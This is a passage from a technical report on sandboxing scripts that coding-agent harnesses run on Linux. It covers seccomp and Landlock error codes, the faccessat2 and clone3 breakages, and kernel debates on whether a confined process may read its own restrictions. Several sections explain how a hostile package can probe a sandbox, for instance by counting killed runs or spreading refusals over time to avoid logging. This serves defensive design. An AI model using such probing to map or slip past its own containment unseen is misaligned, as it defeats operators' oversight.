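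This approach works less well for an agent, because its Python script may start pip, git, a compiler and the project's tests. These programs all inherit the script's filter, so the filter has to allow every call that any of them needs. Tsai and colleagues found 11,680 different sets of calls among 31,433 applications, so a few short lists are unlikely to cover an agent's tools. A list for Python and everything a developer might start from it would probably be close to Docker's default.

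The harness could also use a separate list for each phase. For the sales script, the install phase needs internet sockets to download packages, execve to start programs and chmod to make files executable. The tests also need execve, but they usually don't need internet sockets. They may still need local sockets to reach a test database, so the filter should check which kind of socket the tests request.

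| Approach | During installation | During the tests | When it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list for Python | Permits internet sockets and execve | The same | A tool needs an unlisted call, or the tests misuse their internet access |
| One list per phase | Permits internet sockets, execve and chmod | Permits execve and local sockets | One command installs and tests, or a test has to download data |
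| A short list, with requests for more | Grants internet sockets on request | Normally grants nothing extra | Requests interrupt the work, or the reviewer approves everything |

The lists for the two phases differ by only a few calls, so the change of phase barely reduces the kernel code the script can reach. It helps mainly by preventing the tests from opening an internet connection and sending the sales table to a stranger.

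Agents also don't move through phases in a fixed order. An agent may install packages, run the tests, discover that a package is missing and install again. If both installations ran in the same confined shell, a filter that can only become tighter would block the second. The harness can avoid this by starting each command from a process outside the sandbox, with its own filter. SysComb's least-privilege mode could restore the blocked calls, but only if its recording contained that transition, and the harness can't record in advance every order a model might choose.

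If a program can request more access as it runs, no one has to predict the order in which it will need system calls. A supervisor can hold a call while it decides whether to allow it, or the command can fail and the harness can run it again with a more permissive filter. Running the command again may repeat work it had done before it failed, such as a change to a database.

The harness also needs a person or a rule to decide whether to allow an unusual call. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so asking them each time would add little protection. Most users probably couldn't judge a request for "socket", though they could more easily understand "let pip connect to the package registry". An automatic rule could approve that request during installation, but a malicious package that pip runs would then get the same access.

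Requesting permission makes the most sense for system calls that are dangerous and rarely needed. If a test written in C crashes, the agent may need a debugger, which uses ptrace. The harness could permit ptrace for that one debugging command and refuse it for all others.

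## What can a confined process learn by trying and by asking?

Before a program can request more access, the program or its harness has to find out what access is missing. The program can attempt an operation and check the result (probing), or query the system for the restrictions that apply to it (self-inspection).

### What a refusal reveals

If the sales script tries something its sandbox doesn't allow, the result depends on the sandbox, and most results have more than one possible explanation.

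| What the process gets | Obvious explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EPERM | The user lacks the right to do this | A seccomp filter or a security module refused it |
| EACCES | The file's permissions rule it out | A Landlock rule refused it |
| ENOENT | The file doesn't exist | Unveil hides it, or bubblewrap left it out of the sandbox |
| ENOSYS | The kernel is too old to have the call | A filter imitates an older kernel, or the supervisor has exited |
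| Death by SIGSYS | A filter killed the process | Few |
| Success | The call worked | A filter or supervisor reported success without running it |

The script can often narrow down why a call failed by making a second one. If Landlock blocks it from opening the SSH key, the script gets EACCES, but Landlock can't yet restrict stat, so the script can still look up the key's owner and permissions. It can then see that the developer's account may read the key and conclude that something other than the file's permissions blocked the open.

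ENOENT, the "no such file or directory" error, reveals less because files are often missing for ordinary reasons. Many developers have no SSH key, so a missing key is no evidence of a sandbox. But if the sandbox hides a file that every Linux system has, the process can tell that it is confined.

A killed process learns nothing. Its parent sees a SIGSYS, which doesn't identify the forbidden system call, but the parent may know what the child was about to do. Killing therefore hides little from a script that can start child processes, as nearly every script in a coding agent can.

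Faking success hides the most from a program but is the hardest response to maintain. If a filter reports that setuid succeeded without running it, the program can check its user ID and find it unchanged. To hide this, the sandbox would also have to fake the user ID and any later result that depends on it. A program that doesn't check will continue as if its user ID had changed.

### faccessat2 and the wrong error code

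Ordinary programs already use the error code from a refused call to determine what to do next. In 2020 and 2021, this broke a lot of software in containers.

Most Linux programs make system calls through glibc, the GNU C library. When Linux gains an improved version of a call, glibc tries the new one first. If the result is ENOSYS, glibc treats it as a sign that the kernel is too old and uses the older call. It normally passes any other error on to the program, because an error such as EPERM presumably means that the kernel supports the call but refused the request.

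Docker's filter returned EPERM for every call it didn't list, including calls that didn't exist when the list was written. On a kernel that had the new call, glibc therefore treated EPERM as a real refusal and never tried the older call.

The first of the two calls was faccessat2, which checks whether a process may read, write or execute a file. The older faccessat has no argument for options, so glibc had to approximate some checks itself. Fedora ran into the problem early with the container tool systemd-nspawn, and temporarily patched glibc to treat EPERM like ENOSYS. Fedora's developers then removed the patch because they thought only that tool needed it. Berrangé (2020) reported in *glibc* on 20 November 2020 that Fedora's development version no longer worked in Docker containers.

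Other users added cases to the report. The statistics program R stopped with a message that its own folder didn't exist. A shell script that had just been made executable failed a test of whether it was executable. Builds that use autotools, a common set of build tools, failed because they first check that the root folder is accessible. The installer for systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, checks whether /var is writable before it creates a log folder there. The check failed, so the installer skipped the folder and finished without an error. These programs had access to the files, and the filter had blocked only the check.

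Weimer (2020), in *[PATCH] syscalls*, proposed a way to tell the two kinds of EPERM apart. The program repeats the call with an invalid argument, such as a null pointer. If the kernel runs the call, it returns an error about the argument. A filter that refuses the call by its number returns EPERM again. Weimer, who works on glibc, also drafted the code in *[RFC] Linux*, but he found it ugly and wanted the kernel developers' approval first.

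Kernel developers rejected his proposal. Christian Brauner replied that the container standard should require ENOSYS and that the kernel shouldn't work around other people's mistakes. Christoph Hellwig called the proposal "completely insane". Greg Kroah-Hartman defended EPERM, arguing that the call exists but the filter doesn't permit it.

Jann Horn explained why Kroah-Hartman's description, though accurate, doesn't help the program. The kernel normally applies the same checks to equivalent calls, so if one fails, there is no point in trying the other. A filter that allows only the older call breaks this rule. A program that can't tell why the new call failed may have to retry with the old one even on systems where the new one works, and so lose any protection that only the new call offers. Weimer added that an EPERM from faccessat2 can also come from a security module. Falling back to the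 old approximation would then hide the refusal that the new call was created to report.

The fix came from Docker's runtime, runc. Sarai (2021), in *seccomp: prepend -ENOSYS stub to all filters*, called the EPERM default "a fairly significant mistake". He proposed his change on 19 January 2021, and runc adopted it on 31 January. It adds about ten instructions to the front of a filter that may have 900. These instructions return ENOSYS for any system call with a higher number than all those in the filter. Linux numbers its calls roughly in the order they are added, so such a call is probably newer than the filter.

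An unlisted call with a lower number still gets EPERM, on the assumption that the filter's author considered it and left it out. The discussion in *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls* had traced the underlying problem to filters using the same error code for calls their authors had rejected and calls their authors had never heard of.

On 9 March 2021, Berrangé confirmed that the new runc solved his problem, and Red Hat closed the report on 4 May as not a bug in glibc. That didn't help people whose containers ran on older hosts. Vorel, in *[RFC PATCH] Linux*, named openSUSE Tumbleweed and Arch Linux as affected too. Because of a badly chosen error code, several users switched off the seccomp filter to get their builds working again, and so lost its protection.

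### clone3 and the useful false answer

The second call was clone3, which starts processes and threads. On 27 July 2021, Weimer (2021), in *RFC*, asked whether the upcoming glibc 2.34 should avoid using it. That version tried clone3 first and used the older clone only if clone3 returned ENOSYS. In the containers of GitHub's test service, clone3 reportedly returned EPERM instead, so programs there could no longer start threads.

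Sarai's fix should have prevented this. It probably failed because Docker had updated its filter that January to permit several newer calls, including close_range, a harmless call that closes many descriptors at once. Before the update, clone3 (number 435) was above the highest number in the filter and got ENOSYS. Adding close_range (number 436) put clone3 below the highest number, so runc treated it as a call that Docker had deliberately left out. Berrangé, who suggested this explanation, wasn't fully convinced of it and found runc's rule very hard to reason about.

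Szabolcs Nagy, another participant, wanted ENOSYS for everything unless a filter's author asked for a different code. Sarai agreed that he would have designed it that way if he were starting from scratch, but existing filters relied on EPERM for old calls such as clone. If clone returned ENOSYS, which means the call doesn't exist, a program would have nothing to fall back on.

dimstar, in *[Bug 1190670] New*, reported in September that openSUSE containers also failed under Docker with "Operation not permitted". ALT Linux changed its own glibc to use clone after EPERM as well, according to a message Vorel (2021) quotes in *upgrade to glibc-2.34 uses clone3*.

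Docker's own fix, in version 20.10.10, was an explicit rule that returns ENOSYS for clone3. Gravi and Berrangé (2021), in *[20.10 backport] seccomp*, explain why Docker didn't permit the call instead. Docker's filter permits clone only with certain flags, which it can check because they are in a register. Clone3 takes its flags from a structure in memory, which a seccomp filter can't read. After ENOSYS, glibc falls back to clone, whose flags the filter can check.

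On a recent kernel, ENOSYS is a false answer to a clone3 call, because the kernel does have clone3. But the accurate error, EPERM, stopped programs from starting threads, while ENOSYS let them run under the same restrictions as before. Filter writers should therefore choose an error code based on what the program will do next. This is harder with model-written code, because the reaction partly depends on how the model responds to the error message.

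A later comment on the original runc report describes the problem recurring with a Fedora 37 library, which failed on close_range because the host's runc was still too old. The project's developers worked around it by running the container in privileged mode, which removes far more protection than allowing that one call would have.

### Four levels of disclosure

Probing has practical limits because a script that tests whether it may delete a file will lose the file if the test succeeds, an attempt may end the process, and the system may log every refusal. Operating systems therefore also let a process query four levels of information: what the kernel supports, whether the process is confined, whether a particular operation would succeed, and what the whole policy is.

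| Level | Where the process asks | What it learns | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel support | Seccomp's GET_ACTION_AVAIL, or the file actions_avail | Which filter actions the kernel supports | Nothing about its own filter |
| Kernel support | Landlock's version and errata queries | Which restrictions the kernel can apply, and which known faults it has fixed | Nothing about its own rules |
| Confined or not | The file /proc/self/status | Its seccomp mode, and on newer kernels the number of filters | Needs access to /proc |
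| Confined or not | PR_GET_SECCOMP, an option of the call prctl | Its seccomp mode | Asking can kill the process |
| Confined or not | Capsicum's cap_getmode | Whether it is in capability mode | |
| Confined or not | SELinux or AppArmor label, in /proc/self/attr | The name of its label or profile | Not the rules behind the name |
| Confined or not | Its access token, on Windows | Whether it runs in an AppContainer (Windows' app sandbox), and with which capabilities | Each file also has its own access list |
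| One operation | access or faccessat2 | Whether it may read, write or execute a file | Ignores Landlock's rules |
| One operation | SELinux and AppArmor permission queries | Whether a label has a given permission | The policy can forbid the query |
| One operation | sandbox_check, on macOS | Whether its profile permits an operation, or whether it is confined at all | Apple doesn't document it |
| Whole policy | ptrace, with an option that returns a seccomp filter | The filter's instructions | Closed to any process under a filter |
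| Whole policy | Capsicum's cap_rights_get | The rights on a descriptor | One descriptor at a time |
| Whole policy | The list of mounts, under bubblewrap | The folders in the sandbox, and which are read-only | Needs access to /proc |

### What the kernel supports

Programs mostly query kernel support so that they can build their own sandboxes. According to Linux man-pages, the kernel handles an unrecognized filter action by killing the process. A developer who only wants to log a call, using the LOG action added in Linux 4.14, could therefore kill the program on an older kernel.

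In early 2017, Tyler Hicks of Canonical proposed a read-only file that lists the supported actions. Lutomirski (2017), in *[PATCH v3 1/4] seccomp*, suggested a system call instead, so that a sandboxed program without file access could get the list too. Hicks asked whether such a program existed. Lutomirski called his concern "semi-theoretical", but he had written code that removes most of its file tree before installing a filter, so the library that builds the filter can no longer read the file.

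Linux 4.14 introduced both the file and the call. Administrators can read the file, and a confined program can make the call if its existing filter allows it. Hicks had wanted administrators to be able to check the list easily, while Lutomirski was concerned about sandboxed programs. The list is the same for every process on the machine, so a process can't use it to learn anything about a particular sandbox.

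Similarly, Landlock's version query returns ENOSYS if the kernel doesn't have Landlock and EOPNOTSUPP if Landlock was disabled at boot, according to Salaün. But a seccomp filter can also return ENOSYS for this query, as Docker's does for clone3. A program under such a filter would treat Landlock as missing from the kernel and might continue without sandboxing itself.

### Whether the process is confined

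The sales script can usually learn that it is under a filter by reading one line of /proc/self/status, where 0 means no seccomp, 1 means strict mode and 2 means a filter. It can also call prctl with the option PR_GET_SECCOMP, but this is riskier. Strict mode doesn't permit prctl, so the kernel kills a strict-mode process that calls it, and the call can therefore return 0 or 2 but never 1. A filter can also cause the process to be killed for making the call.

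Each of these queries covers only one mechanism. A script that reads 0 may still be confined by Landlock or a virtual machine. Under gVisor, the Sentry supplies the contents of /proc, so the result reflects the Sentry's own seccomp support, not the filter that confines the Sentry on the host.

A process can learn more from a label than the label's level in the table suggests. A process in a Docker container on Ubuntu will often find that its AppArmor profile is named docker-default. Docker publishes that profile, so anyone who recognises the name can look up the rules. The profile may well be in a model's training data.

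### Whether one operation would succeed

Programs usually need to check whether one particular operation is allowed, and these checks give the least reliable results. If the script calls access() to check whether it may read the SSH key, the call can succeed, because the file's permissions allow it and Landlock can't yet restrict that family of calls. When the script then opens the key, Landlock refuses with EACCES. In the faccessat2 failures, the check failed even though the operation would have worked.

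Capabilities have the same problem. The capget call lists the capabilities a process holds, but Landlock can forbid their use without removing them from the list. Salaün warns developers not to rely on capget to check whether a capability is usable, and says that a process can find out whether the policy permits an operation only by trying it.

SELinux, AppArmor and macOS can answer a query by checking the policy itself, which avoids this mismatch. Even then, the result applies only to the mechanism queried and only at the time of the query.

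### The whole policy

Linux can return a process's seccomp filter through ptrace, mainly for tools that save a running program and restore it later. The caller needs an administrator right and must not be under seccomp itself, so no process confined by a filter can use this feature, even one with administrator rights. Landlock's two queries don't return the process's own rules either.

A process can learn much more under Capsicum and bubblewrap, because their policies consist of things it can already see. In Capsicum's capability mode, a process can do only what its descriptors allow, and it can query the rights on each one. Inside bubblewrap, the file tree is the file policy, and the list of mounts shows every folder in it. Seccomp filters and Landlock rulesets are held inside the kernel, so a process can't read them unless somebody decides to make them readable.

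## Why keep a process from reading its own restrictions?

Linux developers have twice considered a new way to read a process's restrictions, but confined processes did not gain a way to use it on themselves either time. The first proposal grew out of the cache that lets the kernel skip a seccomp filter for calls the filter always permits. In September 2020, YiFei Zhu suggested listing those calls in a file named seccomp_cache in each process's folder under /proc.

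### A file that almost nobody may read

Each line of the file contains a processor architecture, a call number and the word ALLOW or FILTER. ALLOW means that the filter always permits the call. FILTER means that the kernel has to run the filter, which may permit or refuse the call. Under Docker's default profile, calls 134 and 135 are both marked FILTER, although the profile refuses 134, an obsolete call for loading libraries, and permits 135 with certain arguments. A script could therefore use the file to identify most of the calls it can make, but not to determine exactly which calls the filter would refuse.

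Zhu left the file out of the default kernel configuration because some users of seccomp might not want a program to know which calls it can definitely use. Cook (2020), in *Re*, asked who should be able to read the file. Linux often lets a process read sensitive details about any process it could attach to as a debugger. Cook thought this rule might be too loose here, because some containers deliberately stop their processes from examining themselves. He had earlier insisted that reading a whole filter require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrator capability, and he was nervous about weakening that requirement.

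But Cook wasn't sure what the secrecy achieved. He wrote of the "partially imagined safety" of keeping the information from potential attackers, and gave no example of an attack that the file would make easier. He suspected that adding the file was right, since he had put something similar in his own draft for debugging, but he wanted a better case for its usefulness. A configuration option didn't resolve the question, because Linux distributions tend to enable every option.

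In a second message that evening, Cook was still unsure of the best direction, but he gave a practical reason to start with strict permissions. Kernel developers try never to break existing programs, so a file's format is hard to change once programs depend on it. If only administrators can read the file, few programs will depend on it. The developers can also relax the permissions later, which would be much easier than taking access away.

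The deadline for new features in Linux 5.10 had passed by the time Cook settled the last configuration question in October, so the file arrived with Linux 5.11 in early 2021. In the version that Zhu (2020) posted in *[PATCH seccomp 8/8] seccomp/cache*, the file exists only if the kernel was built with a debugging option that is off by default. Reading it requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN on the whole machine, so the capabilities that an ordinary user can get inside a new user namespace aren't enough. The reason given in a code comment is that a sandboxed process shouldn't know what its filters consist of. The option's help text includes a warning that an adversary may be able to infer the filter's logic, but Cook's doubts appear in neither the help text nor the comment.

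### ChromeOS asks which processes Landlock confines

In March 2023, developers of ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, asked for a simpler feature. Oloumi (2023), in *[PATCH 0/1] process attribute support for Landlock*, proposed a file for each process that would read "landlocked:1" if Landlock confined it and "landlocked:0" if not. ChromeOS starts its background services with fixed sandbox settings, and its developers wanted to check that the services on customers' machines ran with those settings. A monitoring service would read the files and report, for example, the percentage of processes under Landlock. This plan didn't require any program to read its own file.

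The first principle in Salaün's reply was that a confined thread should not be able to learn directly that it is confined, or anything specific about its restrictions. He argued that programs that detect a sandbox make unwarranted assumptions and change their behaviour, when they should try to use a resource and fall back on something else if that fails. He made an exception for nested domains. If the sales script confines a child process further, it may inspect the domain it created for the child. The monitoring service could also inspect domains, because it ran outside every Landlock domain and had the necessary rights.

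Günther Noack, another Landlock developer, agreed that programs shouldn't behave differently under Landlock, but he doubted that the kernel could hide it. For example, a thread that can add fewer than the maximum number of layers must already have some. A thread that knows which rules to look for can detect Landlock more easily. Salaün (2023), in *Re*, accepted this but didn't want to make detection easy without a valid use for it. He could think of only two uses, debugging and metrics, and neither involved an ordinary program inspecting itself. He also wanted the file to lead to the domain's rules one day, and wrote that giving a sandboxed process its own configuration "looks like a bad idea".

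In May, Oloumi posted a second version that was meant to follow the principle. The table shows what a program would get from it.

| Program that reads the file | Process the file describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfined | Itself, or another unconfined process | "none" |
| Unconfined | A confined process | Empty |
| Confined | Itself | EACCES |
| Confined | Another process in its own domain or a nested one | Empty |
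| Confined | Any other process | EACCES |

Under this version, a script could still detect that it was confined, because reading its own file returned EACCES, while an unconfined script would get "none". The script could also read the file of another process in its domain, such as pip, and the empty result would show that Landlock confined them both. Salaün asked for a check that would stop processes in the same domain from learning about each other. His original proposal had also avoided the EACCES problem, because a thread would never see a file about itself, whether or not Landlock confined it. But Oloumi hadn't found a way to make a file in that part of /proc visible to only some readers.

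The proposal stalled for an unrelated reason. When several security modules were active, the kernel passed requests for these files to only one of them, so a Landlock file would have blocked the SELinux information that ChromeOS already used. Paul Moore, who maintains the framework that the modules share, wanted to replace the files with system calls anyway. The calls under review let a process query only its own attributes, and Salaün wanted Landlock to refuse such queries, so the developers discussed adding another call for querying other processes. When the discussion ended on 1 June 2023, they were still debating what to call the attribute, and nobody had accepted a patch.

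### What Linux merged instead

Since then, Linux has gained ways to monitor Landlock from outside. The changes in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v6.15-rc1*, from March 2025, let the kernel log refused requests and give each domain a unique ID. But the log can't be used to calculate the percentage that ChromeOS developers wanted. According to *[PATCH v3 00/23] Landlock audit support*, the kernel writes a description of a domain when it first logs a refusal there, so a process that stays within its limits never appears in the log.

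Linux 7.3 comes closer by adding tracepoints, which let an administrator record chosen events inside the kernel. Salaün lists one for when a process enters a domain. An administrator who recorded these events from startup could work out which processes Landlock confines. None of the listed changes lets a confined process query its own status. In July 2026, Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v2 1/3] landlock* still described an introspection interface as yet to come and gave tracepoints as an example.

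### Would programs misuse the knowledge?

The two debates include two arguments for secrecy, that programs would misuse knowledge of their restrictions and that attackers would use it to map the sandbox. A third is that the rules themselves may contain secrets. Each argument applies to different information, so a reason to hide one thing may not justify hiding another.

Salaün's argument about misuse is strongest against a status that indicates only whether a process is confined. Suppose a library in the sales script skips every download if it finds that Landlock confines it. It would skip even downloads over port 443, which the policy described earlier allows. Noack pointed out that a parent process may already have applied a trivial policy, in which case the script cannot learn from the status what it can do. If a Linux distribution started every program under such a policy, the library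 would stop downloading anything, even though the policy forbade almost nothing.

Nobody in the Landlock discussion gave an example of a program that had misused information about its sandbox status. Programs do act on preliminary checks, as the systemd installer did in the container failures of 2020 and 2021. But in that case an ordinary check on a folder returned a wrong result, which isn't quite the behaviour Salaün feared.

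The argument is weaker when a program can see its exact rules. A library that can see that port 443 is open has less reason to guess, but it could still be wrong, because a seccomp filter may block the socket or a proxy may block the host. An operation succeeds only if every mechanism allows it, so one mechanism's rules can show that an attempt will fail but never that it will work. The library would still have to try the download, and the rules would only let it skip attempts that Landlock is certain to block.

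A program that sandboxes itself sets its own restrictions, so it already has that information. Keeping a process from reading its restrictions therefore makes a difference only if something else confined it, as is the case for every script that a harness starts.

### Does an attacker gain a map?

A hostile package installed through pip could use a list of permitted system calls to attack the kernel. The list would show which kernel code the package can reach, and so which known flaws are worth trying.

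Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, the sandbox should stay secure even if the package has the list of restrictions. Docker publishes its default filter, so hiding that filter from a process in a container achieves very little. A policy written for a single run isn't public, but code in the package can still detect much of it by testing which operations are blocked.

Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, takes a similar view in a draft threat model that defines which failures count as security bugs in Landlock. It is a security bug if a confined process does something its policy should refuse, but not if the process learns what the policy allows from error codes or response times. Landlock only tries to avoid leaks that are easy to avoid. For example, it increases domain IDs in random steps, which hides the exact next number but not the order in which domains appeared.

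The draft may still change. Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, wanted much of it shortened or moved and thought that domain IDs and logging didn't belong in a threat model. The August edition of the official design page, Salaün's *Landlock LSM* (2026), doesn't include the draft, but it lists security policy leaks among the attacks that Landlock's rules should avoid enabling. Together, the two documents treat a leaked policy as undesirable, but not as a failure of the sandbox.

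### What secrecy buys

The value of secrecy depends on how much harder it makes the package's work. Suppose n operations would be useful to the package and the sandbox refuses d of them. For simplicity, assume the package can try each operation without side effects and the result doesn't depend on the arguments.

If the sandbox returns error codes, the package can try all n operations in one run and record which d fail. If the sandbox kills the process, each run ends at the first forbidden operation, which the parent process records and leaves out of the next run. After d killed runs, only permitted operations remain, and one more run finishes cleanly. The package may need fewer runs if it can match the first few refusals to a published policy. If the sandbox lets the package query the policy, a single query shows which operations are forbidden.

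| Response of the sandbox | Runs | Refusals that could be logged | With n = 350 and d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an error | 1 | d | 1 run, 50 refusals |
| Kills the process | Up to d + 1 | Up to d | Up to 51 runs, 50 refusals |
| Answers a query | 1 | 0 | 1 run, no refusals |

The numbers in the last column are close to those for Docker's default filter. Zhu measured less than a microsecond for a trivial call, so trying 350 calls could take less than a millisecond. Killing the process at each forbidden call raises the number of runs from 1 to 51, but each run can be a short child process, and starting 51 of them probably takes less than a second. Killing becomes a serious obstacle only if the harness ends the whole session at the first forbidden call, which would also end sessions that made such a call without probing the filter.

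The package ends up with the same list in all three cases, but it leaves behind up to 50 refusals as evidence if it has to explore and none if it can query the policy. Withholding the policy does little to keep a determined attacker from learning it, and the main benefit is that the exploration becomes visible.

Operators can see a process exploring its restrictions only if something records the refusals. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel normally logs when a seccomp filter kills a process, but it logs a returned error only if the program that installed the filter requested this or an administrator is auditing the process. So a filter that returns errors, which is the quickest kind to explore, is also the least likely to leave a record.

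Landlock has a similar gap. According to Linux kernel documentation, it logs refusals by default if the kernel's audit system is running. But Salaün's design page describes a separate logging setting for programs that a process loads after restricting itself, and that setting is off by default. In the earlier example, Python is such a program, so the kernel would count the requests it refused from Python but wouldn't log them unless the harness had turned that setting on.

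Logging every refusal creates a different problem. According to the cover letter for the audit patches, a program that sandboxes itself should run into its own limits only if somebody has compromised it, so each refusal deserves attention. A program confined by a separate tool may not know its limits, and can fill the log with harmless refusals. Hiding the limits forces the hostile package to probe for them, but it also leads honest programs to trigger the same kind of refusals. Fifty refusals within a millisecond would still stand out, but they might not if the package spread them over an hour of tests.

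### When the rules contain secrets

The calculation assumes that the package can list everything it wants to try. It can realistically do this for a few hundred system calls, or even all 65,535 TCP ports, but not for file paths and host names. If the policy allows connections to an internal server with an unusual name, the package could confirm a correct guess but would probably never make one. A query that returned the allowed names would reveal the server's name without any guessing.

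The risk of letting a process read its restrictions depends on whether they are written as an allowlist or a list of prohibitions. An allowlist contains only things the process may already use. The sales script can list the files in its project folder, so it learns little from a rule that names the folder. A host name is more useful to an attacker because the package could now contact a server it didn't know about, although a server that hostile code could damage shouldn't have been on the list. A list of prohibitions is riskier to disclose because it names what its author wants to protect. The path of a forbidden folder might contain the name of a client or an unannounced product.

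Layers can also come from different people. An employer might apply one Landlock layer to every program on a laptop, and the developer's harness might add another. Salaün's draft threat model assumes no trust between such layers. If the script could read every layer, it would see the employer's rules as well as the harness's. The exception for nested domains doesn't expose these rules, because it lets a process inspect only the domains beneath its own.

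The format in which a process is shown its restrictions can also disclose folder names. Landlock stores the folder in a rule as a reference to a file system object, so the kernel would have to work out the folder's path before showing it to anyone. The new tracepoints write the full path, even if the process sees only part of the file tree. An administrator needs the full path to find the file, but it would show the confined process the names of the folders above its own, which often include the user's name.

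Seccomp filters raise none of these concerns because they contain only system call numbers and argument values, not paths or host names. Zhu's file therefore could not have disclosed such secrets, whatever the reasons for restricting it.

### Hiding the sandbox itself

Salaün's principle covers the fact of confinement as well as the rules, but Noack objected that a thread can infer that it is confined. Researchers had already met the same difficulty with virtual machines, which are often used to study malicious software. Some malicious programs behave harmlessly when they detect that they are running in one. In *Compatibility Is Not Transparency* (2007), Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues concluded that building a virtual machine that no program could tell apart from real hardware is fundamentally infeasible, and also impractical because of the engineering work and the loss of speed.

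Compatibility and transparency are different goals for a virtual machine. A compatible virtual machine has to run ordinary software correctly, whereas a transparent one has to match real hardware in everything a hostile program can measure. Virtual processors and devices behave slightly differently from real ones. The software that runs the virtual machine uses memory and cache space, and some operations take longer than on real hardware. A virtual machine can adjust its own clock to hide the delay, but a program with network access can check that clock against an outside one. Each correction takes work and usually slows the machine, and new hardware introduces new differences.

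Hiding particular facts about the host is much easier than hiding the sandbox itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared microVM products and found that two leaked none of the host facts they checked for. Code inside could still tell that it was in a sandbox, because a machine that started a minute ago, contains a single project and can reach the internet only through a proxy would look like a sandbox even if its virtual hardware imitated real hardware perfectly.

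## Why let a process see its restrictions, and how much of them?

In the ChromeOS discussion, Salaün advised that a program should try what it needs and fall back on something else if the attempt fails. This works well if a failed attempt does no harm and the program can tell what to do next. The argument for letting a process inspect its restrictions depends on situations where one of these conditions doesn't hold.

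### Where an attempt falls short

Suppose the sales script deletes last year's charts and then downloads a package to draw the new ones. If the sandbox blocks the download, the developer has no charts. The script could check beforehand whether it may use port 443, but even if Landlock allows the port, the proxy may block the host. It would be better to download the package first and delete the charts afterwards.

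Landlock's own setup had a problem of this kind, because an ordinary process had to set its no_new_privs flag first and could never clear it. If the restriction then failed, for example at the limit of 16 layers, the process lost the use of sudo without being any better confined. Since version 11, according to Salaün, a process can have the kernel set the flag only if the restriction succeeds. This all-or-nothing attempt covers every cause of failure, including those that a query for the number of free layers would have missed.

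A browser or build tool that sets up its own sandbox inside another has a harder choice. Bazel, Google's build tool, tests its Linux sandbox by running a command that does nothing inside it. The test is harmless and covers every obstacle, including Landlock's ban on changing mounts. But if it fails, Bazel still has to decide whether to run the build steps without its own sandbox. That is fine inside an agent's sandbox that already blocks the network, but riskier on an unprotected laptop whose Linux distribution restricts user namespaces, and the error may be the same in both places. Information about the outer sandbox would help if it included the rules and not just the fact of confinement.

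A developer who retries a failed operation to diagnose it gets the same error code again. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that many system administrators dealt with refused access by trial and error and ended up granting too much access. The researchers consider poor feedback a fundamental cause. The people who switched off Docker's seccomp filter in 2020 to get their builds working fit this pattern.

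Some programs should refuse to start if their expected confinement is missing. Chromium stops with the message "No usable sandbox" if it can't set up its own on Linux, and Sandlock stops if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old. Both build the sandbox themselves, so they can rely on the results of their own calls. A program that depends on someone else's sandbox can test it only by attempting something forbidden, which will succeed if the sandbox is missing. The harness can make the test safe by placing a decoy file outside the permitted folders for the program to open. But the decoy tests only one rule, and the network might still be open, so a query that returned the rules would be better.

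The build tool and the developer need rules and reasons, which would also be useful to a hostile package.

### A second policy for the explanation

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) studies this conflict for people whose permissions depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the temperature. A bare refusal leaves them guessing what would have to change, while a full explanation can reveal a confidential policy. The paper's solution is a second policy, called a meta-policy, that governs how much of the first one the system may disclose. The framework in the conference version, *KNOW Why your access was denied* (2004), represents the access policy as a decision diagram and uses cost functions to choose the feedback.

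A decision diagram checks conditions in a fixed order until it reaches a decision. Suppose the tests in the sales project find that a package is missing and try to contact the registry, under this policy:

```
1  Is the installer running?              yes: go to 2    no: go to 3
2  Is the host the package registry?      yes: ALLOW      no: go to 3
3  Has the developer approved the host?   yes: go to 4    no: REFUSE
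4  Does the employer block the host?      yes: REFUSE     no: ALLOW
```

The installer isn't running and the developer hasn't approved the registry, so the sandbox refuses at condition 3. To find useful feedback, the system can compare the present situation with each route to ALLOW and add up the weights of the changes needed. The designer chooses the weights, which here are 1 for starting an installation and 5 for asking the developer.

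| Route to ALLOW | What would have to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 2 yes | Start an installation | 1 |
| 1 no, 3 yes, 4 no | Get the developer's approval | 5 |
| 1 yes, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no | The registry would have to be some other host | Impossible |

If the meta-policy lets the system mention the first three conditions but not the fourth, the system can send the message that the easiest route leads to, "the registry is available during installation".

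Suppose the tests instead contact a server that the developer has approved but the employer blocks. Only condition 4 prevents the connection, and the meta-policy hides that condition because the employer's list includes a company that the employer secretly plans to buy. The system can report only that it refused the connection. But if every other refusal comes with a reason, a refusal without one reveals that a hidden rule exists. To avoid this, the system would also have to withhold the reasons for some refusals that it could safely explain.

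A message about how to get access helps a malicious package just as much, because the package can then make its connections during installation. Each message may reveal only one condition, but after enough different attempts the package could reconstruct everything that the meta-policy doesn't protect. The designer therefore has to consider what the system might disclose over a whole session. The meta-policy can also treat readers differently, giving the developer the full reason and the script only an error code.

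### Designs between silence and full disclosure

A refusal with a reason is one of several ways to disclose part of a policy:

| Design | Who learns what | Can the information be out of date when someone uses it? | Does exploration leave a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no status | The process learns whether one mechanism confines it | "Confined" normally stays true, but "not confined" may not | Normally not |
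| Check of one operation | The process learns whether it could do one thing | Yes, because the policy or the file may change first | Normally not |
| Refusal with a reason | The process learns which condition failed | Yes, by the next attempt | Yes, if the sandbox logs refusals |
| Nested domains only | A process learns the rules of domains beneath its own | Only if those domains change | Normally not, but the process can't explore its own limits this way |
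| Log for the operator | An administrator learns what the sandbox refused | It describes the past | Yes, the log itself |
| Request to a supervisor | The supervisor learns what the process wants, and the process learns the outcome | No, if the supervisor carries out the operation itself | Yes, if the supervisor keeps the requests |

Letting a process check whether a single operation is allowed is the weakest option, because the result can be wrong by the time the process acts and probing the sandbox this way is the hardest to notice. Salaün explains that the kernel sometimes tests a permission speculatively, for example when a process reads another process's status file. Even Landlock neither logs nor counts a refusal in these cases, though it still enforces it. A sandbox could log every query, but programs that check before each step would then fill the log.

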